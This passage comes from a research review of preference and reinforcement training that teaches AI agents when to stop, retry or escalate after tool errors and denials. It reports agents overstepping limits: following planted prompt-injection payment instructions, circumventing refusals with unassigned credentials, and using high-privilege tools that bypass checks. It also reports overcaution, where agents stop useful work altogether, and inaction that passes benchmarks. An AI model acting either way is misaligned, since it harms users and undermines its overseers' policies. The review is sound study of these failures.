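Counterexample pairs are therefore the natural tool for misleading codes. The post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* compares ties with "aimed preferences", in which the better response has less of the spurious feature. One example is a pair whose better response rightly carries on after a misleading 403. Each aimed preference reduces the weight on that feature more than a tie does, but developers can write them only for cues they have identified. Ties can also weaken unidentified cues, if the two responses happen to differ in them.

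Too many aimed preferences can also push the weight on the code, $b$, below zero. This happens in the worked example if the data contain only coded refusals and misleading codes. The smallest solution with a margin of 1 is then $a=b=-0.5$ and $c=2$, so the agent is less inclined to stop at a refusal with a familiar code than at one without a code. Adding ordinary failures and refusals without codes brings $b$ back to zero.

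Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, teach a model new facts by marking a reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. Many of the model's answers are correct and differ from the reference only in style, so these pairs have the wrong label, and ordinary DPO trains the model away from correct answers as well as from its own style. Their method uses a second model to find these pairs, reverses their labels and weights them by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of pairs with a real factual difference. If two pairs in five differ in fact, each of the three reversed pairs has a weight of 2/3, and the net push on style is $2-3\times\tfrac23=0$.

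The balance is exact only at the start of training, and it assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair. Balancing removes the mean route but not leakage, because reversing a pair changes the sign of both feature differences, so their product stays the same. Escalation data could contain a similar mistake. If developers collect an agent's own responses to denials and mark every response that did not stop as rejected, they will train the agent against permitted detours as well as circumvention. Someone then has to find and correct those pairs.

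All these remedies depend on the labels. A commenter on the post about tie training asked what happens when judges can see only how good a response looks after careful inspection, not its true quality. The researchers agreed that tie training cannot take a model beyond what such judges can detect, although it can still weaken cues that a careful judge would reject. For escalation training, the people who write the pairs need to know whether anyone refused. If they decide that by looking for "403", their counterexamples will contain the same confusion as the refusals.

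### Where a large model may depart from the theory

The theory assumes that a model has a fixed set of features, that training changes only their weights, and that the changes are small enough for a straight line to approximate the curve $\sigma$. Moya and colleagues put the error of that approximation below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. Beyond that range, correcting for the flattening of the curve restored the predicted size of the spurious weights in one of their log-linear experiments.

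The researchers acknowledge in their post that training a language model could instead change its beliefs, the way it represents features or the character it plays. They still expect the picture of changing weights to be roughly right for short training after the main phase, because there is some evidence that language models represent many features linearly, and changing weights is plausibly the easiest way to lower the loss. Their own evidence from language models comes from one small model and artificial data.

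The split between $b$ and $c$ also depends on how strongly the model represents each feature before training, and equal shares were a convenient assumption. Suppose the signal for familiar error text is twice as strong as the other two. Each update then raises its weight twice as fast, and each unit of weight has twice the effect, so the code accounts for two thirds of the total change. If the agent still stopped at 69% of coded refusals, it would stop at 58% of misleading codes but only 23% of refusals without a code. A model that began with a strong representation of who may decide what would instead stop more often at refusals without a code than at misleading codes. Escalation training may therefore affect two models differently even if they train on identical pairs.

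Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the response never appears in the comparisons, provided that training can adjust each response separately. Under that condition, pairs about refusals would have no effect on timeouts, and the agent would not learn to stop at every error. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every situation, so training on refusals can also change how the agent responds to timeouts. How far the change spreads depends on how similar a 403 and a timeout are inside the model, which only an experiment can measure.

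The worked example also treats every way of carrying on as the same. In an actual escalation pair, the rejected response uses a credential that nobody gave the agent for the task, whereas carrying on after a timeout means sending the same request again. DPO can lower its loss by making the agent less likely to use such credentials, and a model that mainly learns this could keep retrying after timeouts as often as before. The effect of training therefore depends on the rejected responses as well as the situations. If every rejected response shows plain circumvention, the model can learn partly to avoid circumvention itself. If some show ordinary retries, rejected because a refusal came first, the pairs directly teach that retrying is wrong, and the model has to work out from the situation when that applies.

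## An experiment that trained agents on denied calls

An agent can give up one kind of action without stopping work altogether. Yu found this after training agents with DPO on tool calls that a rule-checking program had denied. The agents made far fewer forbidden calls, but they also stopped making many permitted calls with the same tools.

None of the training pairs rewards asking a person for help. The forbidden calls mostly come from *prompt injection*, an attack that plants instructions in data the agent reads. In the main experiment, the checker judged training runs only after they ended, so the agent never received a "403" or any other denial. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents react to the wording of an error. The surface cue here is the name of a tool. An agent can learn to pay only recipients its user has named, which resembles the authority rule, or it can learn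 to avoid the payment tool.

### Rules that a program can check

Yu used simulated applications from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which were built to test agents against prompt injection. Each test combines a user's request with an attacker's goal. In the banking application, a user may ask the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, while planted text contains an instruction to send the attacker as much money as possible. Ordinary code then checks the result to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded.

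The rule checker, called a *gate*, came from a companion project. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a compiler that turns a written policy into rules that a program can apply to each tool call. AgentDojo has no policies, so they wrote a one-page policy for each application. A banking rule forbids a payment unless the user has named the recipient or the recipient already appears in the account's history. The gate keeps the user's messages apart from text that tools return, so a planted claim that the user has approved a transfer does not count as approval.

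The gate applies its rules literally and sometimes makes mistakes. When a user asks the agent to pay a bill, the gate refuses the payment because the account number appears only in the bill. A travel rule allows a calendar event only if the user has asked for some change, which the gate detects mainly by searching for twelve words such as "schedule" and "update". One user asks the agent to "add an event", but "add" isn't on the list.

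### The pairs and the comparison groups

Yu trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model with about eight billion parameters. The model attempted each training task several times, with and without an attack, producing 2,351 runs. The gate replayed these runs and marked every call it would have denied. Yu then fine-tuned the model on 158 runs that completed the task without a forbidden call, and applied DPO to 113 pairs. The chosen run in each pair completed the task and broke no rule. The rejected run came from the same task and ended right after the turn containing the agent's first forbidden call.

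AgentDojo's users give one instruction and never reply, so an agent that paused to ask about a doubtful payment would normally fail the task. A run that failed this way could not be used as a chosen example in training.

For the test, Yu set aside 23 user tasks from the banking, travel and workspace applications and paired each with every attacker's goal in the same application. The training had included the same attackers' goals, but with other user tasks.

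DPO might reduce forbidden calls regardless of what the rejected runs contain. Yu tested this by training comparison models on the same chosen runs but different rejected ones. The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model and the last row, which have one result each. A *violating run* contains at least one call that the gate would deny.

| Training | Violating runs | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
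|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Fine-tuning on compliant successes, no DPO | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| DPO against runs with a denied call | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| DPO against failed runs without a denied call | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| DPO against any failed runs (55% with a denied call) | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| DPO against runs where the attacker succeeded (54% with a denied call) | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |

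Fewer violating runs remained after training when more of the rejected runs contained a denied call. When none did, DPO did no better than fine-tuning alone. That comparison group had only 73 pairs, but a model trained on 73 of the gate's own pairs reached 6.2%, so the number of pairs does not explain the difference.

The same gate labeled the training data and determined the violation rate in the test, so an agent that learned the gate's mistakes would also score well. AgentDojo's count of successful attacks, which does not depend on the gate, fell almost to zero. But it fell just as far when Yu trained against successful attacks, so the gate's labels showed an advantage only on the violation rate.

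### Signs that the agent learned the boundary

To test whether the agent could tell permitted calls from forbidden ones, Yu took 41 points from runs of the training tasks. At each point, the agent could use a *guarded* tool (one that a rule covers) on either a permitted or a forbidden target. For example, it could pay a recipient the user had named or one an attacker had planted. The model wrote its next turn, and the gate checked any call in it. Yu repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

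| Model | Permitted call | Forbidden call | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 8 (19.5%) | 23 (56.1%) | 10 (24.4%) |
| Qwen3-8B after DPO with the gate's labels | 10 (24.4%) | 0 | 31 (75.6%) |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 6 (14.6%) | 8 (19.5%) | 27 (65.9%) |
| Qwen3-4B after DPO with the gate's labels | 10 (24.4%) | 0 | 31 (75.6%) |

The forbidden calls disappeared and the permitted ones became slightly more frequent, as they would if the models had learned the boundary. But if the 8B model had only learned to pick the right target, most of its 23 forbidden calls would have turned into permitted ones. Instead, permitted calls rose by two and cases with neither call rose by 21. In the 4B model, both rose by four. The test also lasted a single turn, so it can't show whether an agent that made neither call would have made the permitted one later.

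Of the 41 starting points in this test, 13 also occurred in rejected runs from the 8B model's DPO data. None occurred in the 4B model's rejected runs, and it still made no forbidden calls, so memorization is an unlikely explanation for the zero counts. But all the starting points come from training tasks, so the test provides little evidence of how either model would separate the two kinds of call in a new task.

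Training also cut the share of runs with violations from 37.7% to 11.0% under an attack with new wording, so the agent had not just memorized the phrases of the training attack.

In a harder test, Yu trained the model only on banking and travel and tested it on workspace, which has its own rules and tasks. The share of runs with a violation fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, close to the 14.1% of a model trained on all three applications. Most of the improvement came from the two guarded tools that workspace shares with travel. The share of runs with a forbidden calendar event fell from 22.6% to 8.3%, and the share with a forbidden email from 16.1% to zero. Among the tools that only workspace has, forbidden email deletions fell from 2.6% to zero, but forbidden file deletions rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. An agent that had carried over a rule about targets the user hasn't named should have made fewer forbidden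 deletions of both kinds, so the results look more like those of an agent that had become wary of calendar and email tools.

Training with a checker can carry over to tools with unfamiliar names. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) rewarded a 4B model for following prescribed procedures. On held-out tests, which included renamed tools, its accuracy rose by 38 points and its compliance by 17.5. The rules covered the order and content of calls in invented arithmetic tasks, not permissions. The reward also counted required calls, so an agent that avoided its tools would have lost points.

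### Signs that the agent avoided the tools

An agent that makes no tool calls can't break a rule about them. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), a DeepSeek model's tool calls seemed to become safer when its instructions encouraged tool use, but the share of its conversations without any tool call rose from 7.3% to 35.4%. Once the researchers accounted for this, the improvement largely disappeared.

Yu therefore also counted permitted calls. The table shows how many calls the 8B model made per 100 held-out runs under attack, in one training run.

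| Tool | Permitted calls, before and after | Forbidden calls, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Send money (banking) | 24.4 → 2.2 | 91.1 → 0 |
| Create a calendar event (travel) | 16.7 → 0 | 21.4 → 0 |
| Create a calendar event (workspace) | 3.2 → 0 | 25.8 → 8.6 |
| Create a file (workspace, no rule) | 8.4 → 8.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Append to a file (workspace, no rule) | 9.0 → 8.0 | 0 → 0 |

The drop in money transfers is weaker evidence of avoidance than it seems. The gate permits payments to anyone in the account's history, even if an attacker asked for them, so some of the transfers the model stopped making were probably unwanted. The model's success rate on banking tasks also stayed at 40%.

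The evidence from calendar events in travel is clearer. Travel had two held-out tasks that required the agent to change something, each run with seven attackers' goals, for 14 runs in total. The model succeeded in nine of these before training and none afterwards, which helped halve its overall success rate in travel from 33.3% to 16.7%. One of the two tasks was the request to "add an event", which the gate would wrongly refuse, but the gate would have allowed the other. The 41 test points show the same division between tools. The 8B model's ten permitted calls were all payments or emails, and it made no hotel reservation or calendar event even when the target was permitted.

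The agent's use of tools without a rule hardly changed, and in workspace its success on tasks that require a change rose from 12.9% to 23.7%. So the agent had become reluctant to use particular tools that often appeared in rejected runs, rather than passive in general, as it would under the every-error rule. That is closer to the wording rule, with the tool's name in place of "403".

### The airline agent that stopped making changes

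The most extreme result came from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline customers and must follow a written policy, such as getting the customer's confirmation before changing or canceling a booking. After Yu fine-tuned the 8B model on successful conversations, it made an average of 0.78 database changes per conversation and succeeded in 40.0% of conversations. After Yu then trained it with DPO against runs that broke the policy, it made no changes in 60 conversations.

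The model still succeeded in 31.7% of them. The benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, so an agent that never changes anything passes whenever the right outcome is no change. Reporting only the success rate and the number of violations would have shown a modest loss of performance and perfect compliance.

Yu attributes the collapse to the makeup of the pairs. Almost every successful airline run already complied with the policy, so the gate's verdict added little information about the chosen side. The rejected side was mostly the kinds of changes the tasks required, but made in the wrong circumstances. The result comes from a single training run, and some test tasks were also in the fine-tuning data.

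An agent can make fewer changes and succeed more often. When Yu and colleagues placed the gate in front of an untrained model with 26 billion parameters, its changes per conversation fell from 1.41 to 0.46, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. Without the gate, two thirds of its changes had broken a rule. The gate returned each denial as an error that named the rule and quoted the policy, so the agent could ask for the missing confirmation or revise its plan.

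*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports that DPO also raised an agent's average airline score from 0.667 to 0.713. Each training pair was built at the step where a good run and a bad run diverged, and a filter removed pairs whose rejected action was correct. The gain depended on the training settings, some of which made the model lose much of what it could do before.

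In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) found the same kind of collapse with reinforcement learning that penalized agents for breaking checkable rules. In a theorem-proving test, penalizing errors without rewarding success drove success to nearly zero in all three training runs, because an agent that attempts nothing makes no errors. They call this the "inaction trap". An airline agent fell into it even when it was rewarded for success, if the penalties covered general habits such as confirming before a call. Penalties drawn from the airline's own procedures avoided the collapse, but the agent did no better than with the reward for success alone.

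### Permitted examples were needed but not enough

Yu concludes from these results that DPO can teach an agent when to use a guarded tool only if the tool appears in both permitted and forbidden contexts. If payments occur only in rejected runs, "never pay a recipient the user hasn't named" and "never pay" fit the training pairs equally well. Similarly, if a 403 error always occurs together with an actual refusal, the agent can't tell from the pairs which of the two it should respond to.

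Yu checked the condition by counting how often each tool was used legitimately in 3,345 training runs. The money-transfer tool did not meet it because no compliant run contained a legitimate transfer. The only successful transfers paid the account number printed in a bill, and the gate blocked those. The travel calendar tool met the condition with 25 legitimate uses, but the agent still stopped calling it, so a mixture of contexts may be necessary but was not sufficient.

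The count probably overstates how many examples the model learned from. It includes 994 runs that Yu collected with the gate switched on and did not use in the main training, and a legitimate use in a run did not necessarily end up in the chosen half of a pair.

The gate's mistakes also removed useful examples. Of 570 successful training runs, 71 contained a denied call, and in 26 of these the denied call was the change the user had requested. None of these runs could serve as a chosen run. Yu recommends replaying the untrained model's runs through the gate before training to find requested actions that it blocks, but the experiment kept the faulty rules.

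Yu then rebuilt the pairs so that each tool had at most twice as many rejected calls as legitimate uses. Overall success rose from 40.0% to 43.9%, and 11.0% of runs contained a violation, compared with 9.2% in the corresponding run with the original pairs. The gain in success came from workspace tasks. Success on travel tasks stayed at 16.7%, and the model still completed none of the travel tasks that required a change.

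A limit of two to one still lets a tool appear more often in rejected runs than in chosen ones, so DPO can still train the agent to avoid it. That may be why the calendar events did not return, but the experiment can't confirm this because rebalancing also changed the source of the runs and the mix of applications. Workspace, where success improved, went from 26 pairs to 3.

The training data also has to include the desired response. Yu's chosen runs came from the model's own attempts, so a model that never asks for help can't supply examples of asking. Li and Shi ran into this problem in a task where the agent had to read an access-control file and request access before it could write to a protected file. No method that relied on rewards alone taught the agent to do this, because it never tried the required steps and so there was nothing to reward. After a single scripted demonstration,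 it completed the task every time.

### Where to cut the rejected run

In the main experiment, each rejected run ended at the denied call. DPO makes the harmless steps in a rejected run, such as opening a file, less likely along with the forbidden one. Cutting the run at the denied call removes all later steps but keeps the forbidden one. A cut at a random point can fall before the forbidden call, leaving only permitted steps in the rejected run.

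Yu compared the two cuts on the same rejected runs. The share of violating runs was 9.2% with the cut at the denied call and 16.9% with a random cut, while success was about the same. At the 41 test points, the model made the permitted call ten times with the cut at the denied call and seven times with the random cut. Cutting at the denied call is likely to be better, but this is uncertain because each variant had only one training run and the 95% interval for the difference in violating runs included zero.

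The choice of runs mattered more than where Yu cut them. Even when cut at random, runs the gate had rejected led to fewer violations than any comparison group. When Yu took runs where the attacker had succeeded and cut them at their first change, violations stayed near 20%, probably because that change was often not the forbidden one.

Cutting the rejected run does not make the two halves of a pair comparable, because they are separate attempts at the same task. Besides the forbidden call, they may differ in the files the agent opened and the order of its steps. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, removed these differences for agents that do household tasks in a simulator. When an agent did something unsafe, they returned the simulation to the step responsible, used a critic's hint to get a safe action from the same model, and deleted the hint. Both responses in the pair then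 followed the same history.

The untrained model safely finished one of 32 test tasks. After DPO on pairs of whole runs, it safely finished none, and Lee and colleagues observed that such agents often became safe by not making progress. The model trained on matched steps safely finished nine, and the one trained only to imitate the safe actions finished seven. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that training on whole-run pairs fails than that training on matched pairs works better than imitation.

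An escalation pair already has this matched form if both responses follow the same denial. That should keep unrelated differences between runs out of the training signal. But the pair doesn't include contexts where the call is permitted, and an agent could still learn to stop after every denial.

### Other models and other training data

Yu's main results come from one family of small models. The three training runs behind each main average used the same pairs and differed only in their random starting point and order, so they show little about how much the results would change with different pairs. The smaller 4B model reached a similar violation rate, 10.2%, but its task completion fell more, from 48.6% before any training to 38.0% after DPO.

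Other training against prompt injection has also made agents avoid their tools. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested defended models on all 97 of AgentDojo's user tasks without a real attack. Two 8B-class models trained with SecAlign, a DPO defense, refused to use a tool at the first step in 46% and 47% of the tasks, before they had read any outside data. The undefended versions refused in at most 1%. A related model trained with Meta's version of SecAlign never refused in this way and completed 85.6% of the tasks, about as many as an undefended model. So DPO against attacks doesn't always lead to avoidance, but we can't tell from this comparison which difference in the data or the method prevented it.

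A broader experiment suggests that the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness is common. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) applied DPO to four small open models on tasks where a legitimate request could cause harm, such as deleting files to free disk space. Across all the training setups, safer models were less helpful, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. Training for both at once moved the models to another point on the same line.

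In some of the training data, the agent gathered information with its tools and then gave the user clear options without acting itself, which usually earned a perfect safety score and a high helpfulness score. This is close to good escalation, but none of the training setups led the models to do it consistently. Plaut's pairs compared whole runs by their scores, so they did not isolate the moment when the agent should have turned to the user.

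## Experiments that also train on cases where carrying on is right

Training can teach an agent to keep working after a harmless error. In the experiments with the clearest measurements, agents earned rewards for retrying a failed tool and then used more powerful tools less often. Training on preference pairs that discourage needless refusal has had more mixed effects, and some of the agents became less useful. None of these experiments trained an agent on an error that looks like a denial but isn't one.

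### Tasks where every error is harmless

*When Lower Privileges Suffice*, the source of the earlier example about an article's publication time, introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task gives the agent six tools, any one of which can do the job. Three are standard, and the other three have greater privileges, so they reach more data, change more than the task requires or skip a safeguard.

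*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent has to change an employee's manager. The standard tools make the change through the personnel system, a planning tool or a change form. One of the high-privilege tools writes straight to the employee database and bypasses the usual checks.

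The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as one caused by maintenance, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. The high-privilege tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns, so even after all three standard tools fail, it can still retry one of them.

The main measure is the *over-privileged tool use rate*, the share of tasks in which the agent uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three standard ones. A second measure counts how many standard tools the agent tried first, to separate agents that prefer powerful tools from agents that turn to them after an error.

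Six of the eleven models in the original test had rates above 30%, and Qwen3-8B, the model that Yu trained, reached 64.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used a high-privilege tool too early in only 53 tasks, but it did so more often as errors accumulated. It did so in 5 tasks before trying any standard tool, in 13 after trying one and in 35 after trying two.

Parkinson and colleagues ran a control to measure how much of this comes from the errors. Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of tasks when every tool worked on the first try, but used one too early in 56.6% when the standard tools failed first.

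### Training to refuse harmful requests did not transfer

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* tested whether training agents to refuse harmful tasks also makes them careful with powerful tools. It used AgentAlign, an existing method for this kind of training.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before and after | Over-privileged tool use, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0% → 79.5% | 68.8% → 62.5% |
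| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 50.4% → 60.7% |

Both models learned to refuse harmful tasks, but one of them then used high-privilege tools more often than before. This is probably because the requests in ToolPrivBench are legitimate, such as changing an employee's manager, so training a model to recognize harmful requests would not teach it to handle them more cautiously. The test provides little evidence on whether the training teaches models to stop at any error, because the published comparison does not include how many tasks they completed.

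### Rewarding a retry

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* trained a model in two stages. In the first, the model imitated 1,994 example runs written by a much larger model. Each run includes reasoning about what each tool is allowed to do and whether a failure is temporary or means the tool can't do the job, followed by the choice of a standard tool. Preference pairs often lack this kind of reasoning.

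In the second stage, the model practiced on 1,199 new tasks and made eight attempts at each. Reinforcement learning made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The main part of the reward put the possible outcomes in order:

| What the agent did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finished the task with standard tools only | 1 |
| Tried all three standard tools, then used a high-privilege one | 0.3 |
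| Anything else without a high-privilege tool, such as stopping at the first error | 0.1 |
| Used a high-privilege tool before trying all the standard ones | −1 |

Under this reward, giving up at the first error scores higher than using a high-privilege tool too early, but much lower than retrying. The reward serves the same purpose as counterexample pairs, because an agent that stops at every error gets a tenth of the reward it could get.

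The first stage was necessary. When a 4B reasoning model skipped it, the reward soon fell to almost zero and stayed there, because the model rarely produced a successful run to reinforce. Li and Shi's agents had the same difficulty before they saw a demonstration.

After both stages, Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged use fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Qwen3-4B ended at 39.7% and its reasoning version at 18.9%. Scores on general tests of knowledge, arithmetic and tool selection changed little. Qwen3-8B lost less than one point on any test, and the largest drop was Qwen3-4B's, from 79.4 to 76.1 on tool selection.

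### Stopping can pass for restraint

The reported gains don't include how many ToolPrivBench tasks the trained models completed. Parkinson and colleagues showed why this matters by rerunning the 544 tasks on eight models, without training any of them, and also counting completed tasks. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Used a high-privilege tool too early | Used one at any point | Completed the task | Completed it with standard tools only |
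|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 19.9% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 66.9% | 50.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 92.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 70.4% | 76.8% | 6.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score on the benchmark's own measure but completed the fewest tasks. It usually tried each standard tool once, got three temporary errors, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately not used the high-privilege tools. A second call to any standard tool would have worked. This is close to stopping at any error, although the model stopped only after three. The experiment does not show which part of the model's training produced this behavior.

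Kimi K2.5 had the opposite problem. It tried the standard tools first and then turned to a high-privilege one in most tasks. The main measure doesn't count this once the agent has tried all three standard tools.

When Parkinson and colleagues instructed the models to use the least privilege necessary and, after a failure, to retry the tool or try others at the same level, Claude's completion rate rose from 19.9% to 32.0%. It used only standard tools in nearly all of the tasks it completed. So in at least some cases, Claude had stopped because it didn't consider retrying, or didn't think it appropriate, rather than because it couldn't recover.

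Some of the drop from 64.9% to 27.0% could also be due to stopping. There is some evidence against this. During training, the 4B reasoning model's average reward came close to the maximum, which would not have been possible if it had stopped often. But this evidence comes only from the training tasks and from one model.

Comparisons of rates between laboratories are also less trustworthy than before-and-after comparisons within one setup. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of over-privileged use was 55.9% in the original test but 12.9% when Parkinson and colleagues measured it. In their setup, the model often responded to its first error by calling a tool that did not exist, which ended the run.

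### Training on retries and escalation together

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a 4B model on some tasks where the agent should recover from a failure and others where it should hand the matter to a person. The agent can run terminal commands, call tools, escalate or give a final answer.

The reward gives 0.60 for completing the task, 0.20 for gathering enough evidence and 0.10 for a correct escalation. It subtracts points for using more authority than the task needs, repeating actions in a loop and attempting actions that the environment blocks. Tu and Tu set the necessary authority separately for each task, so the agent loses no points for a powerful action that the task requires.

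After training on 1,500 tasks, the agent safely completed 98.5% of its runs on held-out tasks, up from 64.4%. On ToolPrivBench, though, its rate of over-privileged use was 45.0%, almost the same as the untrained model's 45.2%. Only 145 of the training tasks involved recovery or escalation, and whatever the agent learned from them did not carry over to new tools and errors.

Tu and Tu then trained the agent on 400 more tasks. Half were repeats from the first round, to keep the agent from forgetting them. The other half, modeled on ToolPrivBench, included temporary failures that called for a retry, tempting shortcuts, and tasks that required escalation. Over-privileged use on ToolPrivBench fell from 45.0% to 38.1%, and completed tasks rose from 514 to 533.

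The agent did not improve its score by giving up, because it completed more tasks without using a high-privilege tool too early. Before the extra training, it made that mistake in 245 of the 544 tasks, so it completed at most 299 without it. Afterwards, it completed 533 tasks and made the mistake in 207, so it completed at least 326 without it.

Safe successes on temporary failures rose from 121 to 142 of 152 runs, which is good evidence that practice with retries improves retrying. The result is weaker evidence about escalation, because Tu and Tu give no separate figure for the tasks that needed a person. They also picked the best of three training runs. In the routine check, the one they chose safely completed 97.6% of runs, compared with about 86% for the other two.

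### Preference pairs against needless refusal

These experiments all relied on rewards. Yin and colleagues instead used DPO, with preference pairs that come closer to the counterexample pairs escalation training would need. They began with a 7B model that had learned to use tools through reinforcement learning and had picked up a habit of inventing them. It made up a tool or its result in 90.2% of requests when it had no tools, and in every request when it had only an irrelevant one.

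Their pairs rejected both an invented result when the necessary tool was missing and an evasive refusal when it was available.

| Model | Invents a tool when it has none | Misuses or invents a tool when it has an irrelevant one | Score on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool-use training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After the tool-use training | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| With an added instruction not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
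| After DPO on both kinds of pair | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO made the model considerably more honest, but the model lost about half of its earlier gain in tool use. The counterexample pairs did not prevent this loss, though they may have limited it. Yin and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the honesty pairs alone, so the size of the counterexamples' effect is unknown. The tool-use score also doesn't show whether the model lost points by declining tasks or by using its tools badly.

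Training a model to invent fewer tool calls can make it less useful, but it doesn't always. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on an open model from Nvidia, found that a small amount of DPO reduced invented tool calls and raised the model's accuracy on reasoning problems. The preference data was labeled by the correctness of the answer and the conditions for using tools. This result is an exception to Yin and colleagues' conclusion that reducing invented tool use unavoidably makes a model less useful.

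*ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) reports the most direct attempt to correct excessive caution with counterexample pairs. Liu used DPO to train an assistant for financial advisers on 2,038 pairs of responses to sensitive questions, ranked by compliance officers. The model then refused needlessly in 8% of cases. After Liu added about 300 pairs that ranked a helpful response above an overcautious one, the rate fell to 1.5%. The finished model broke the compliance rules in 0.8% of cases.

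That is a large effect for roughly one added pair in eight, but Liu also doubled $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 at the same time. The higher $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference model, which could have reduced needless refusals without any new pairs. Separate runs would have shown how much each change contributed. The pairs also concern the wording of financial advice, where most of the evidence is in the response itself rather than in facts about who has authority.

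Training on both harmful and harmless tasks can also make an agent more or less cautious overall without making it better at telling the two apart. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models by reinforcement learning, using another model to compare pairs of runs on the same task and pick the safer and more appropriate one. The method also let the agents make an explicit safety check before acting. The tests used harmful and harmless tasks that differed only in intent, as well as attacks with planted instructions.

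| Model | Harmless tasks refused | Harmful tasks refused | Direct injection attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 43% → 19% | 94% → 88% | 19% → 28% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 13% → 23% | 86% → 89% | 46% → 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% → 15% | 74% → 87% | 55% → 42% |

Phi-4 started out very cautious and became less cautious about everything, including attacks. Qwen3-4B-Thinking became more cautious and refused harmless tasks more often. Only Qwen2.5-7B changed roughly as developers would want, with a much larger rise in justified refusals than in needless ones. The same training can therefore reduce needless refusals in one model and increase them in another, so a developer has to measure both needless refusals and failures to refuse attacks for each model.

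### Errors that only look like refusals

The prompt used to write ToolPrivBench's tasks forbids errors such as "Permission denied" and "Unauthorized", so the benchmark covers only one of the four cases, ordinary failures. An agent that stops whenever it sees such words would carry on through all 544 tasks, and so would an agent that stops only when someone with authority has refused.

The training tasks follow the same design, so they can correct an agent's habit of stopping at every error but not its habit of reacting to words. The same is true in the worked example that adds only ordinary failures.

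Training on harmless errors alone may teach a habit that is wrong after a refusal. Suppose the personnel system returns an error when the agent tries to change the employee's manager. Switching to the planning tool is sensible if the system is down, but if the personnel department had frozen the record during a dispute, switching would circumvent its decision. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* gives full reward for switching, because no standard tool is ever off limits in its tasks. It also gives 0.3 for using a high-privilege tool after three failures, more than an agent earns for stopping at the first error, although three refusals would not make using that tool any more permissible.

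The other experiments fill few of these gaps. The missing tool in Yin and colleagues' pairs limits what the agent can do, but it isn't a decision anyone made. Tu and Tu's escalation tasks require the agent to support its reasons for involving a person, but Tu and Tu don't say which of these tasks, if any, begin with a denied call. The closest training for refusals without a familiar code is Li and Shi's protected-file task, which had no counterpart where the file was open and asking would have wasted time.

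None of these studies includes a training experiment on the remaining case, a familiar code without a refusal. The closest example is in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), which turns an agent's own mistakes into training data and scores possible corrections for security, usefulness and needless refusal. In one of the mistakes, a user asks for a summary of calendar invitations and wants a harmless reminder marked as reviewed. The agent refuses the whole task without opening the invitations because the reminder mentions account security. The equivalent for tool errors would pair a 403 that GitHub returns for a rate limit with a chosen response that waits and tries again.

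## Evidence from refusal training and from training with reasons

Chat models trained to decline harmful requests often also decline harmless ones that contain similar words. Researchers call this *over-refusal*, and their work on measuring and reducing it shows how declining spreads to cases that don't warrant it. An agent might similarly stop at a 403 error that isn't a denial. This evidence is indirect, because these models receive requests from people, not denials from tools.

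### Harmless requests with alarming words

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe questions that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The questions cover ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence in video games. The researchers then changed as few words as possible to make 200 unsafe questions, for example about killing a person. They ran some models with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

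| Model | Safe questions fully declined | Safe questions partly declined | Unsafe questions fully declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 without it | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

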